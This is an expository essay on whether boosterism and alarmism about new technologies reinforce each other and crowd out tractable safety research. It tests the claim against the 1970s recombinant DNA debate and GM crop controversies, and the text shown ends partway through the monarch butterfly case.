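# How boosterism and alarmism feed each other in debates about new technologies, and what this does to safety research

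## What the claim says and how it could be tested

New technologies tend to attract both large promises and large warnings, which often rest on the same belief about what the technology will be able to do. In 1923 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane read his paper *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* to the Heretics Society. He predicted "ectogenesis", pregnancy outside the female body, by 1950 at the latest, and expected genetics to soon modify individuals and eradicate some common diseases. Nine years later his friend Aldous Huxley mocked those promises in the novel *Brave New World*. Huxley questioned whether anyone should want such a world but accepted Haldane's assumption that biologists could build it. The Lausanne scholar Marc Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, adds that Haldane's paper became famous because of Huxley's satire.

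Boosterism is the public promotion of a technology through large claims about its benefits, made to win money, support or freedom to act. Alarmism is public warning of very large harm from a technology, whether or not the warning is correct. The most extreme warnings are about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Some scholars of innovation hold that boosterism and alarmism feed each other, and that this harms serious discussion of a technology's problems. Pierre-Benoît Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* (2010), argued that huge promises can start endless debates on pointless issues while relevant ones are not properly discussed, and that each side becomes trapped by its own hyperbole. His examples were nanotechnology and genetically modified crops. He suggested that the size of a promise is linked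 to the strength of the reaction, but did not test this.

### Four premises

Applied to safety research, the claim needs four things to be true:

1. Boosterism and alarmism cause each other.
2. The quarrel between them takes up attention, money or people.
3. Without the quarrel, those resources would have gone to safety questions that researchers could answer.
4. Institutions can reverse the loss.

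In the first premise, coupling means that a rise in boosterism causes a rise in alarmism, or the reverse. An increase in both kinds of newspaper article at the same time does not establish coupling, because a third factor, such as a striking laboratory result, could have caused both increases.

Crowding out happens when one line of work loses attention, money or people to another. The COVID-19 pandemic was close to an experiment on whether public concern can be crowded out in this way. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but that worry about climate change did not fall. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) found that from 2019 to 2021 there were fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were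 higher, even though more people were using Twitter. Traditional media covered climate change more in 2021, however, so attention did not fall in all media. The analogy with technology is also loose, because a pandemic and climate change are separate subjects, whereas reading about either a remote or an everyday danger from one technology may lead people to read about the other.

It is harder to establish where the resources would otherwise have gone, because spending that never happened can't be observed. A tractable safety question is one about harm that existing methods can answer, such as how toxic a particle is at a given dose. A newspaper column about human extinction may displace a sports column without affecting funding for toxicology. But when a grant panel funds a study of a remote scenario from a fixed budget for hazards, less money is left for toxicology. The premise that the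 resources would otherwise have gone to tractable safety questions is therefore much more plausible for earmarked research budgets and scarce specialists than for public debate.

The usual proposed remedy is a middle-ground agenda, a research programme on tractable safety questions that people who disagree about the technology's future can all accept. A test would compare an institution's work before and after it adopted such an agenda, ideally using a field without one as a comparison. Even a well-intentioned agenda may not work. In *The Economy of Promises* (2008), the physicist Richard Jones observed that efforts to anticipate the social and ethical effects of nanotechnology had raised expectations, because discussing the ethics of an extreme scenario makes it seem more credible.

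### How promotion and alarm could drive each other

Boosterism and alarmism feed each other most simply through a shared belief in the technology's power. Suppose a promoter announces unprecedented control over genes. A critic accepts the claim and reasons that a power able to remake crops or bodies could also wreck them. People then take the warning as further evidence that the power exists, which helps the promoter. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, a study of expectations in biotechnology, described risk and opportunity as two sides of the same exaggeration, each inflating the other. Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that turns a promoter's exaggerations into dangers. A metaphor can also spread the belief from one camp to the other. In a talk titled *Three things that Synthetic Biology should learn from Nanotechnology*, Jones remarked that technophiles find hackers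 somewhat glamorous, while most other people associate them with computer viruses and spam, so a word like "biohacking" excites one audience and frightens the other.

This route counts as coupling only if the critic's belief came from the promoter's claims. It doesn't count if both drew their own conclusions from the same experiment, because the experiment then caused both beliefs.

In the competition for media attention, press offices and editors select for drama because far more stories exist than anyone has time to read. Jones described how academic papers lose their cautious language as they are turned into press releases, until a vague possibility looks almost certain. Brown insisted that research groups take part in this and cannot simply blame journalists. Dramatic promises and dramatic warnings both get through, while moderate estimates drop out. Boosters and alarmists then each have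 to top the last headline, whichever side produced it. Audétat's example is a 2013 estimate by two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, that 47% of jobs in the United States were at risk of automation. It spread through press, television and social networks within weeks of the first headlines. A 2014 Pew Research Center report, in which experts' predictions of lost jobs were balanced by predictions of new ones, made almost no impression.

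Audétat gives no counts for either, so the contrast rests on his own observation of the press. Numbers exist only for promotion. In *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues analysed more than 130,000 abstracts from *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* between 1991 and 2023. Promotional wording predicted more citations and more mentions in online media, which supports the half of the mechanism that concerns boosters.

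Competition for funding can reward claims of large benefits and claims of large harms. Funders have more applicants than money and need a reason to prefer one field to another. Researchers who want to build a technology therefore describe enormous benefits, and those who want to study its harms, who apply to the same or similar panels, have the same reason to describe enormous harms. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, examined the full text of tens of thousands of successful and unsuccessful applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the US National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. Applications with a higher percentage of promotional language were up to twice as likely to succeed. The language may not have caused the success, since people with better ideas may also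 write about them with more conviction. The finding also concerns only language about promise, so it remains open whether language about danger helps applicants too.

The last route is direct reaction against the other side. Joly quotes a US Under Secretary of Commerce who told a conference in 2004 that nanotechnology could feed the hungry, restore sight to the blind and eradicate diseases, and that trying to halt it would therefore be unethical. Anyone who wants a pause after such a speech has to name a harm large enough to outweigh those benefits, and a finding about lung inflammation in factory workers is not enough. Promoters of genetically modified crops presented them as the solution to world hunger, and opponents, in Joly's account, responded by alleging a conspiracy. *Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously* (Felt and Wynne 2007), a report by an expert group on science and governance,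 added that the problem worsens when government agencies become advocates, because public deliberation then quickly narrows to being for or against the technology. Promoters who think the public is irrational and easily scared (a folk theory of public fear) respond to criticism with more promotion.

Reaction is the easiest of the four routes to check because it leaves dated texts that name their opponents, which show who wrote first. With media selection and funding incentives, the choices of editors or grant panels could amplify both sides at once without either side responding to the other.

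### What the sociology of expectations adds

Much of this vocabulary comes from the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies that developed from the 1990s and examines how claims about the future affect the present. Van Lente (1993) argued in an early work, the Dutch doctoral thesis *Promising technology*, that promises turn into requirements, using cases that included the worldwide race for high-definition television. This is now called the promise-requirement cycle. Researchers promise a result, which brings them credibility, money and a period of protection from hard questions. Funders and partners then treat the promise as an obligation. If the researchers produce a convincing enough result, even one far from the original promise, they get another round of funding, but if they produce nothing the cycle usually ends. Audétat notes exceptions, since some fields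 delivered but lost their funding because investors found them unattractive, while others have gone on for years without delivering.

The cycle matters for safety research because funders ask for the results that someone promised. Where the promise was a faster chip or a cure, hazard data become a requirement only in response to a critic, a regulator or an accident. On this reading, some alarm may be necessary before anyone pays for toxicology, which is the opposite of what the crowding-out claim implies.

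Brown added the question of who suffers when promises fail. He drew on van Lente's account of how promises collapse. As doubts accumulate, advocates have to reinforce the promise, until the effort becomes too great and support disappears abruptly. Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, followed this course in Britain. During the 1990s regulators permitted some of the most severe primate experiments allowed under British law, in the expectation that organs would soon be available for patients. A member of the supervising body later told Brown and his colleague Mike Michael that people had often underplayed the harm to the animals and grossly overestimated the benefits. The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight.

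Brown also wrote that hype can misdirect regulators towards unrealistic concerns, which is close to the crowding-out claim. The xenotransplantation case shows a different and arguably more troubling problem. Regulators weigh present risks against future benefits, so an exaggerated benefit can make a real harm seem justified even when there are no alarmists involved. Where safety suffered, the dispute between boosters and alarmists is therefore only one possible cause.

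Felt and Wynne described a system, the economy of promises, in which research money follows claims about future benefits. In their account, promoters construct a fiction in which the technology will solve human problems across a wide range of uses. Uncertainty helps them, because nobody can yet refute their claims. They offer laboratory solutions to social problems without studying those problems in detail. They describe a world race in which latecomers get nothing, and scientists must secure patents early. Felt and Wynne argued that big promises inevitably risk attracting big concerns.

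Jones explained how honest scientists come to exaggerate. The US National Cancer Institute opened a nanotechnology plan by stating the goal of "eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015". The institute did not claim in the plan that nanotechnology would achieve this, but a hasty reader would think it did. Jones suggested that scientists who write this way may doubt that their own project will change the world but still believe that science as a whole will, which makes the individual exaggeration feel forgivable.

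Audétat and the Dutch sociologist Arie Rip describe a regime of promising sustained by three flows: competitive research money, a growing number of applicants for it, and the media's appetite for breakthroughs. The regime is not an institution, and no one is in charge of it. It lasts as long as the flows keep coming together, and could break down if one of them stopped or if trust disappeared.

Within this regime, pessimistic stories can attract support too. A promise becomes more compelling to investors and officials as it becomes more popular, and popularity in Audétat's sense includes fear. In his account, economic growth was almost the only justification funders needed until the mid-1990s. When that argument lost its force, promoters promised to cure cancer and delay ageing. When those promises became too optimistic to believe, they turned to predictions of disruption, which sounded more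 credible because they were bleak. Predictions of mass unemployment from artificial intelligence then put pressure on governments to draw up national strategies, and the excitement eventually attracted investment. This account is suggestive, but investors may instead have been responding to technical progress, since neural networks had begun to translate text better than older methods before the predictions spread.

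### Rival explanations and what they predict

Three rival hypotheses deserve the same scrutiny as the claim. The first is that boosterism and alarmism do not influence each other and have either separate causes or a common one. The second, complementarity, is that concern about one danger increases the attention or money given to others. The third is that the warnings are correct, so the people and money they attract are going where they should. The four hypotheses lead to different predictions about timing, research topics and the safety share, which is the part of a field's research money or papers that goes to studying and reducing its harms.

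| Hypothesis | Timing | Safety share | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling with crowding out | Promises and warnings answer each other; tractable work slows while the quarrel is loud | Falls, or rises only through studies of remote scenarios | Extreme scenarios displace measurable hazards |
| Independent causes | Both follow discoveries, accidents or product launches | Bears no steady relation to the quarrel | Follow the products and methods available |
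| Complementarity | Work on ordinary hazards grows soon after an alarm | Rises | Measurable hazards gain alongside extreme ones |
| Warnings are correct | Warnings come before the evidence of harm, which then accumulates | Rises with the evidence | Converge on the harm in the warning |

More than one row can apply to the same field. A field could show both strong coupling and complementarity if promoters and critics provoke each other while the toxicologists' budget grows. A correct warning about one harm could still leave research on another short of funding. Timing alone is weak evidence, because grants follow public events by a year or more, and a decade-long dispute will overlap with almost anything.

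Whether a warning was correct is also hard to judge. If the harm never appears, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have heeded it and prevented the harm. The record is even less help for existential risks, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction. Assessments of those risks have to rely more on evidence about mechanisms, such as whether a predicted process occurs in the laboratory.

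### Why share and sum can disagree

The result of a test can depend on whether it measures safety funding in dollars or as a share of total spending, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government spends $1,000m on a new technology, of which 1%, or $10m, goes to safety research. If a public alarm cuts the programme to $600m but raises the safety share to 5%, safety research receives $30m, three times as much as before, although total spending has fallen by two-fifths. If successful promotion instead doubles the programme to $2,000m and leaves the share at 1%, safety research receives $20m, but there is twice as much technology to study. Promotion has then doubled the safety effort as measured in dollars but left it unchanged as a share of spending.

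With slightly different figures, the two measures move in opposite directions. If promotion doubles the programme's budget while the share for safety research slips to 0.8%, safety research gets $16m, a rise of 60%. If alarm raises the share fivefold, to 5%, but cuts the budget to $150m, the sum falls to $7.5m. Because the sum is the share multiplied by the budget, alarm increases it only when the share grows by a larger factor than the budget shrinks. At a share of 5%, the break-even budget is $200m.

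Which measure is better depends on the question under study. A test of how one kind of particle affects the lungs costs the same whether ten factories use the particle or a thousand, so the sum spent is the better measure for such work. If every new product needs its own test, the workload grows with the programme, and the share of spending is more informative.

Neither the share nor the sum of safety funding measures how the money is spent. If the alarmed programme spent $24m of its $30m safety budget on remote scenarios that no existing method can settle, tractable questions would receive $6m. That is less than the $10m they would have had in the original programme if all its safety money went to them. Both measures would still rise sharply, and the loss would be visible only in a breakdown by topic.

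## Recombinant DNA, from the 1974 pause to graded containment

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining segments from different organisms outside a living cell. They start with a vector, a short stretch of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The vector is usually a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their chromosome. One enzyme cuts the vector and the foreign DNA so that the cut ends stick together, and another seals the joins. Scientists then put the combined molecule into a host cell, which copies it as the cell multiplies. In the 1970s the host was usually K-12, a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut.

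That choice of host worried some biologists. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called to object that the bacterium grows in people's intestines, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes how the worry spread. At a 1973 conference Herbert Boyer disclosed that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. The scientists present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

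*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a public letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The combined DNA might spread through human gut bacteria and increase the incidence of cancer. The signatories conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and asked NIH to oversee experiments that would measure it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause.

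### Promises and fears from the same experiments

Hopes and fears often appeared side by side. The Spectator (1973) suggested in a single article that doctors might treat some diseases by adding missing DNA, and that a harmless human bacterium might acquire the ability to cause cancer. Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* recounts that researchers hoped engineered bacteria would make drugs such as insulin, but were terrified of creating diseases that would infect laboratory workers and then everyone else. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025) traces how utopian and dystopian talk of a "biological revolution" in the 1960s influenced the public's response to work on bacteria. In 1975 the *New York Times* linked that work to altering human beings to ward off disease or to create "armies of obedient slaves", though the researchers had no such plans.

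The fear and excitement over recombinant DNA look more like effects of a common cause than reactions to each other. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, attributes both to experiments by two graduate students in Berg's laboratory, Janet Mertz and John Morrow. The people who raised the alarm were also developing the technique, so they didn't have to rely on promoters' claims about its power. When they organised a conference on the hazards, they asked the working groups to play down the benefits.

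### Matching containment to estimated hazard

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They disagreed about how dangerous the work was, but nearly all of them could accept the rule set out in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Containment should match the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as evidence came in. At the lowest of four levels, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on leaving and filtered or incinerated the exhaust air. The rule also improved protection against ordinary infections. Fredrickson recalled that biologists had been handling viruses on open tables and sucking up cultures by mouth through pipettes plugged with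 cotton.

For the biological half of the method, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on designing bacteria and vectors that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do no harm. The participants still agreed to defer a few experiments, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference statement as interim rules. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes the two kinds of containment they required. Physical containment ran from P1, standard microbiological practice, to P4, an isolated maximum-security facility. Biological containment ran from EK1, ordinary K-12 with existing vectors, to EK3. For EK2,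 researchers had to weaken the host or vector genetically and show in laboratory tests that the vector's genes almost never survived outside special conditions. For EK3, they also had to confirm this in animals and other relevant environments. Each experiment had to meet a set level of both kinds, so that either barrier could make up for a failure of the other.

| DNA put into *E. coli* | Containment required in 1976 |
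|---|---|
| Mixed fragments from harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Mixed fragments from embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK1 |
| Mixed fragments from birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Mixed fragments from primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| DNA of animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Mixed fragments ranked high because nobody knew which genes they contained. If a researcher purified a bird gene to 99% and showed that no harmful genes were present, one of the two containment levels could drop one step. Primate DNA ranked highest because it might function in people or carry viruses that infect them. The guidelines also prohibited six classes of experiment, including the deliberate release of any modified organism.

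The scheme gave researchers a practical reason to do safety work, since a better-tested host could let them work without a P4 laboratory. By January 1977, though, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so experiments with primate DNA could go ahead only in the few P4 facilities. In *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, NIH acknowledged that the Asilomar recommendations would have permitted research under less strict conditions. But NIH's rules were not law. They at first bound only work that NIH supported, and other federal agencies later required the same of the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

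### The Cambridge hearings

In June 1976 a *Boston Phoenix* cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard" reached Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Vellucci had fought the university for years, and had once responded to commuters' parking by proposing to pave over Harvard Yard. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes the hearings Vellucci convened. He asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country, and reminded a Harvard biochemist that the city's sewers overflowed into the river.

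That summer the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended letting research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health monitoring. The council then passed an ordinance that also prohibited P4 work. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the Asilomar organisers, complained that the ordinance forbade research that NIH allowed. The board is evidence against the claim that a loud quarrel prevents practical work, because it came out of a theatrical dispute and its members, mostly laypeople, produced usable rules within months.

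Promoters and critics provoked each other more directly once companies arrived. In late 1980 a start-up called the Genetics Institute told neighbouring Somerville that the early fears had come from left-wing radicals and headline-seeking politicians. Its founder, Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the aldermen would not issue a permit, and the city seemed ready to consider a complete ban. One alderman asked how Somerville was supposed to feel if the scientists themselves had been frightened five years earlier.

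Another company, Biogen, negotiated with Cambridge instead. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and the council passed a revised ordinance by eight votes to one in April 1981. The comparison isn't a clean test of the two approaches, because Cambridge had already argued over recombinant DNA and Somerville had not. Biogen's managers preferred Cambridge partly for that reason. Scheffler concludes that local rules helped the industry by making the conditions it worked under predictable. By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had passed such rules.

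### Testing the fear in mice

The 1974 letter had warned that bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect people with the virus or give them tumours. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists, turned this into a safety question they could test, using polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory rodents but does not appear to infect people. Mice are polyoma's natural host, so they were good animals for testing whether cloned viral DNA could start an infection.

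Researchers first needed to know how infectious polyoma DNA was on its own. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), Israel, Chan and colleagues, including Rowe and Martin, found that injected viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than whole virus particles. About a thousandth of a microgram was still enough to cause infection when injected, but animals that ate roughly a thousand times as much did not become infected.

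Chan and colleagues then inserted polyoma DNA into a virus that infects bacteria, and tested both the recombinant virus and its DNA in mice and in cultured mouse cells. Preparations with one copy of the polyoma genome never caused infection. Two copies joined together were a harder test, because researchers have to cut the circular genome open to insert it, but two copies in a row contain an unbroken sequence that a cell can turn back into a circle. When injected, the two-copy preparations were at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma virus. None of the preparations infected mice by mouth. If the two studies' scales are comparable, cloning had made the viral DNA at least a hundred times less infectious than it was by itself.

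An earlier plant experiment was also reassuring. In *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, Szeto, Hamer and colleagues (1977) found that the cloned DNA did not infect test plants. In *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments*, however, plasmids holding the whole polyoma genome efficiently transformed rat cells in culture, giving them tumour-like growth. Passage through bacteria had therefore not disabled the viral genes. The mice were presumably protected because it was hard for those genes to get into the right cells intact. The polyoma work also could not settle every fear about recombinant bacteria, since a bacterium that made a toxin could do harm without infecting any animal cell.

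These results came almost five years after the letter, partly because of the precautions. The pause had covered this kind of experiment, and the 1976 guidelines then placed animal-virus DNA in the strictest category. In a later memoir, Fredrickson wrote that the restrictions had "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to determine the actual risks. In this case alarm did delay work on a tractable safety question, but it did so by restricting what researchers could do, and competition for money or attention played little part.

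### Relaxing the rules

Evidence about the fear of an escaped epidemic was available earlier. At Asilomar, two British scientists had presented experiments suggesting that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, but by Fredrickson's account the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such calculations. K-12 also does not normally settle in a healthy gut. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* argued in February 1977 that gut conditions determine which bacteria flourish there, and that only a tiny fraction of bacterial species can cause disease. Later that year, participants at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, rejected the idea that K-12's conversion into an epidemic pathogen was a serious hazard.

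NIH made its first major revision to the guidelines in December 1978, relaxing them, and then revised them about every three months. The baseline polyoma study was published in March 1979, so its publication cannot have caused the first relaxation, although NIH may well have known its own scientists' results beforehand. By about 1982, NIH had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

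LeRoy Walters, an ethicist, judged the process as an insider, having served three terms on the advisory committee. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he estimated that the whole process had set research back by two or three years at most. He thought the initial strictness did less damage than the lack of a clear procedure for revising the rules.

There is still a good case that alarm produced this middle-ground agenda. The letter that raised the alarm also called for experiments to assess the hazards. The Asilomar statement gave high priority to studying how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and noted that molecular biologists did not normally do such work. Without the alarm, probably no one would have fed polyoma DNA to mice to test the risk. This fits complementarity between alarm and safety research better than crowding out. The clearest sign that the alarm diverted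 attention is Fredrickson's estimate that recombinant DNA took up at least half of the NIH director's time from 1976 to 1978, though what it displaced is unknown.

### Who set the agenda, and what they left out

Berg drew up the final invitation list for Asilomar. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, but the conference never formally discussed it. Berg later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that scientists had feared a public debate would place "crippling restrictions" on their field. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) show in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines in both the United States and Europe, so the people influencing the rules came from more countries but were still experts. In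 the United States, NIH funded the research it regulated, and Rowe sat on the advisory committee whose rules the polyoma work would test. The committee did not include a broad range of non-scientists until late 1978.

Experts defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, which made it answerable but excluded other questions. Ethics had already come up in 1971. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts an evening in Sicily that year when students wanted to argue about human engineering, while Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. Even the Cambridge review board put the "philosophical issues" outside its remit.

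The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons. Baltimore told the opening session that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with it. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses. The organisers left this out, and Baltimore explained that participants were split over whether such limits infringed free inquiry. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). In 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. But according to Cobb, the Soviet Union had begun a secret weapons programme using the technique before Asilomar. Calling for a treaty in the conference statement would hardly have stopped that programme, but it could have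 made weapons part of the safety agenda that biologists took from the meeting.

Half a century later, Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) portrayed Berg as reluctant to say whether he regretted speaking out. Historians writing for the anniversary focused more on what the conference had missed. Cobb stressed that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate. Scheffler stressed that university scientists' concerns had dominated accounts of the technology, although at least 95% of its uses were soon commercial. The Asilomar statement had warned of serious problems in large-scale industrial, medical and agricultural use, but left them for later. NIH's guidelines did not bind private companies, although many submitted their plans voluntarily. In June 1982 a Biogen technician mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to answer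 to city officials and sample water from the sewers. Containment also offered no way to judge organisms meant for release, such as crops in open fields.

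## Genetically modified crops from 1994 to today

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have added or altered in the laboratory. In 1994 the Californian company Calgene put the first GM food on sale in the United States, the Flavr Savr tomato, engineered to rot slowly. By 1996 American farmers were planting GM cotton, soya and maize. Most GM crops since then have been herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant or both. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller such as glyphosate (sold as Roundup), so farmers can spray the whole field. Insect-resistant crops, known as Bt crops, make a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that kills certain caterpillars when they eat the plant.

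### Feeding the world and "Frankenfood"

In 1992, two years before the first GM tomato went on sale, Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, used the hostile nickname "Frankenfood" in a letter to the *New York Times*. The nickname did little damage at first, and a clearly labelled GM tomato paste sold well in British shops. In *A Science of the Gray* (2005), Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist at Washington University in St. Louis, describes how that changed when American GM soya arrived in many processed foods at about the time of the mad cow disease scandal. By 1998 British grocery chains were taking GM products off their shelves.

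Monsanto, the company behind the soya, responded with an advertising campaign in Britain that presented GM crops as a way to feed the hungry in poor countries. The campaign failed so badly that Monsanto's chief executive apologised to a Greenpeace convention. In 2000 Monsanto and six other firms set up a public relations body with an initial $250m and made the same promise its main theme. Yet in 1999 more than 99% of the land under GM crops was in the United States, Canada and Argentina. Stone suggests that the firms chose this theme partly because they could all agree on it. They could not agree to advertise lower insecticide use, since some still sold insecticides.

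Promoters of genetically modified crops made Golden Rice their emblem. It was engineered to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children who live mostly on rice. In July 2000 *Time* announced on its cover that the rice "could save a million kids a year", although it was only a prototype. Companies had refused to fund its development, but according to Stone, they soon apparently spent more advertising it than the Rockefeller Foundation had spent developing it.

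This is fairly good evidence that boosters and alarmists were reacting directly to each other. In Joly's account, the promise to end hunger came first and the accusations followed, but in Britain the order was closer to the reverse, because companies made the promise much more loudly after they had lost a market. The replies then became harsher. Ingo Potrykus, who led the development of Golden Rice, told a conference in 2000 that its critics were potentially guilty of murder. *Food Fights*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of a book by Mark Winston, reports his complaint that protest groups countered industry hype by "exaggerating risks, warping facts, and latching on to bad science".

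A shared belief in the power of genetic engineering cannot fully explain this. As *Opposition to transgenic technologies* points out, people accepted medicines made with recombinant DNA. Patients could see what they gained from engineered insulin, whereas shoppers gained little from soya that was easier to weed.

### Stone's case against both camps

In *Both Sides Now*, Stone (2002) argued that both camps relied on fallacies. Promoters treated hunger as a shortage of food, but India had more hungry people than any other country while holding tens of millions of tons of grain above its reserve target. They also assumed that farming in poor countries could not produce more without biotechnology, which did not fit what Stone had seen in the field.

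Critics wrongly treated every GM crop as an instrument of corporate control. Stone's counterexample was cassava that a non-profit laboratory had engineered to resist a virus then devastating East African harvests. Farmers grow cassava from cuttings, so a seed company could not easily control it. Another was apomixis, in which plants make seeds without sex. Hybrid crops lose their extra vigour after one generation, so farmers have to buy new seed, but they could replant seed from an apomictic hybrid because it would breed true. In a 2001 review, Stone complained that the campaigning book *Brave New Seeds* had dismissed apomixis as a way for seed companies to cut costs.

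These errors reinforced each other because both camps had reason to blur the difference between corporate and public research. Companies took credit for work that non-profit laboratories did for the poor, and opponents used the companies' record to discredit those laboratories. Both camps also had an argument against studying the details. When the ecologist Allison Snow found that an added gene could give wild sunflowers an advantage, a biologist wrote that nobody knew how many Africans had starved because of her work. On the other side, the agroecologist Miguel Altieri told Stone that research that tried to be neutral would always serve whoever set the research agenda. Stone's evidence is mostly speeches, advertisements and articles, so it is stronger on how the two camps argued than on whether they changed what scientists studied, for which the safety disputes are a better test.

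### Pusztai's potatoes, 1998 to 1999

Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, was testing potatoes that carried the gene for a snowdrop lectin, a protein that protects plants against insects. In August 1998 he said on British television that rats fed the potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems. He had not published the data. The institute suspended him within days and did not renew his contract, and many people concluded that it was silencing him.

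Pusztai and the pathologist Stanley Ewen published part of the work in *The Lancet* in October 1999. They had fed groups of six rats raw or boiled potatoes for ten days. The potatoes were GM, ordinary, or ordinary with the lectin added. The third diet was a good control because it could separate the effect of the lectin from any effect of the genetic modification. The lectin explained most of the thickening they found in the stomach lining. They thought some changes further down the gut might come from another part of the inserted DNA, or from the process of inserting it.

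The experiment was too short, at ten days, and too small, at six rats per group, to support that conclusion. The diets were also low in protein, and the GM potatoes differed from the parent variety in their nutrients, so something other than the inserted DNA may have caused the changes. The Royal Society had already reviewed Pusztai's data in June 1999 and found flaws in the design, execution and analysis.

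Better work followed slowly. In an EU-funded project published nine years after the broadcast, Poulsen and colleagues (2007) fed rats for 90 days on rice that made the same lectin. They found several differences from rats on ordinary rice but judged none of them harmful. They added that their design could not settle whether the rice was safe, because it lacked a group fed ordinary rice with the lectin mixed in. This was the one control that Pusztai had got right in his shorter experiment.

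### The monarch butterfly, 1999 to 2004

Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which grows in and around maize fields, where pollen lands on it. In *Transgenic pollen harms monarch larvae* (1999), John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University dusted some milkweed leaves with Bt maize pollen, dusted others with ordinary maize pollen, and left a third set clean. They put five caterpillars on each of five leaves per treatment. After four days, 56% of the caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen were alive, compared with all of those in the other two groups. Losey's team matched the amount of pollen to field samples by eye rather than measuring it.

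The result was unsurprising, since monarchs belong to the same order of insects as the pests that Bt maize is meant to kill. According to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, US regulators knew this, but their original assessment had focused on endangered species. The publicity led industry and government agencies to organise joint field research.

The researchers needed to know what share of caterpillars would encounter Bt pollen and how much harm it would do them at the doses found in fields. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. For example, a poison that kills half the animals it reaches does little to a population if it reaches one in a thousand.

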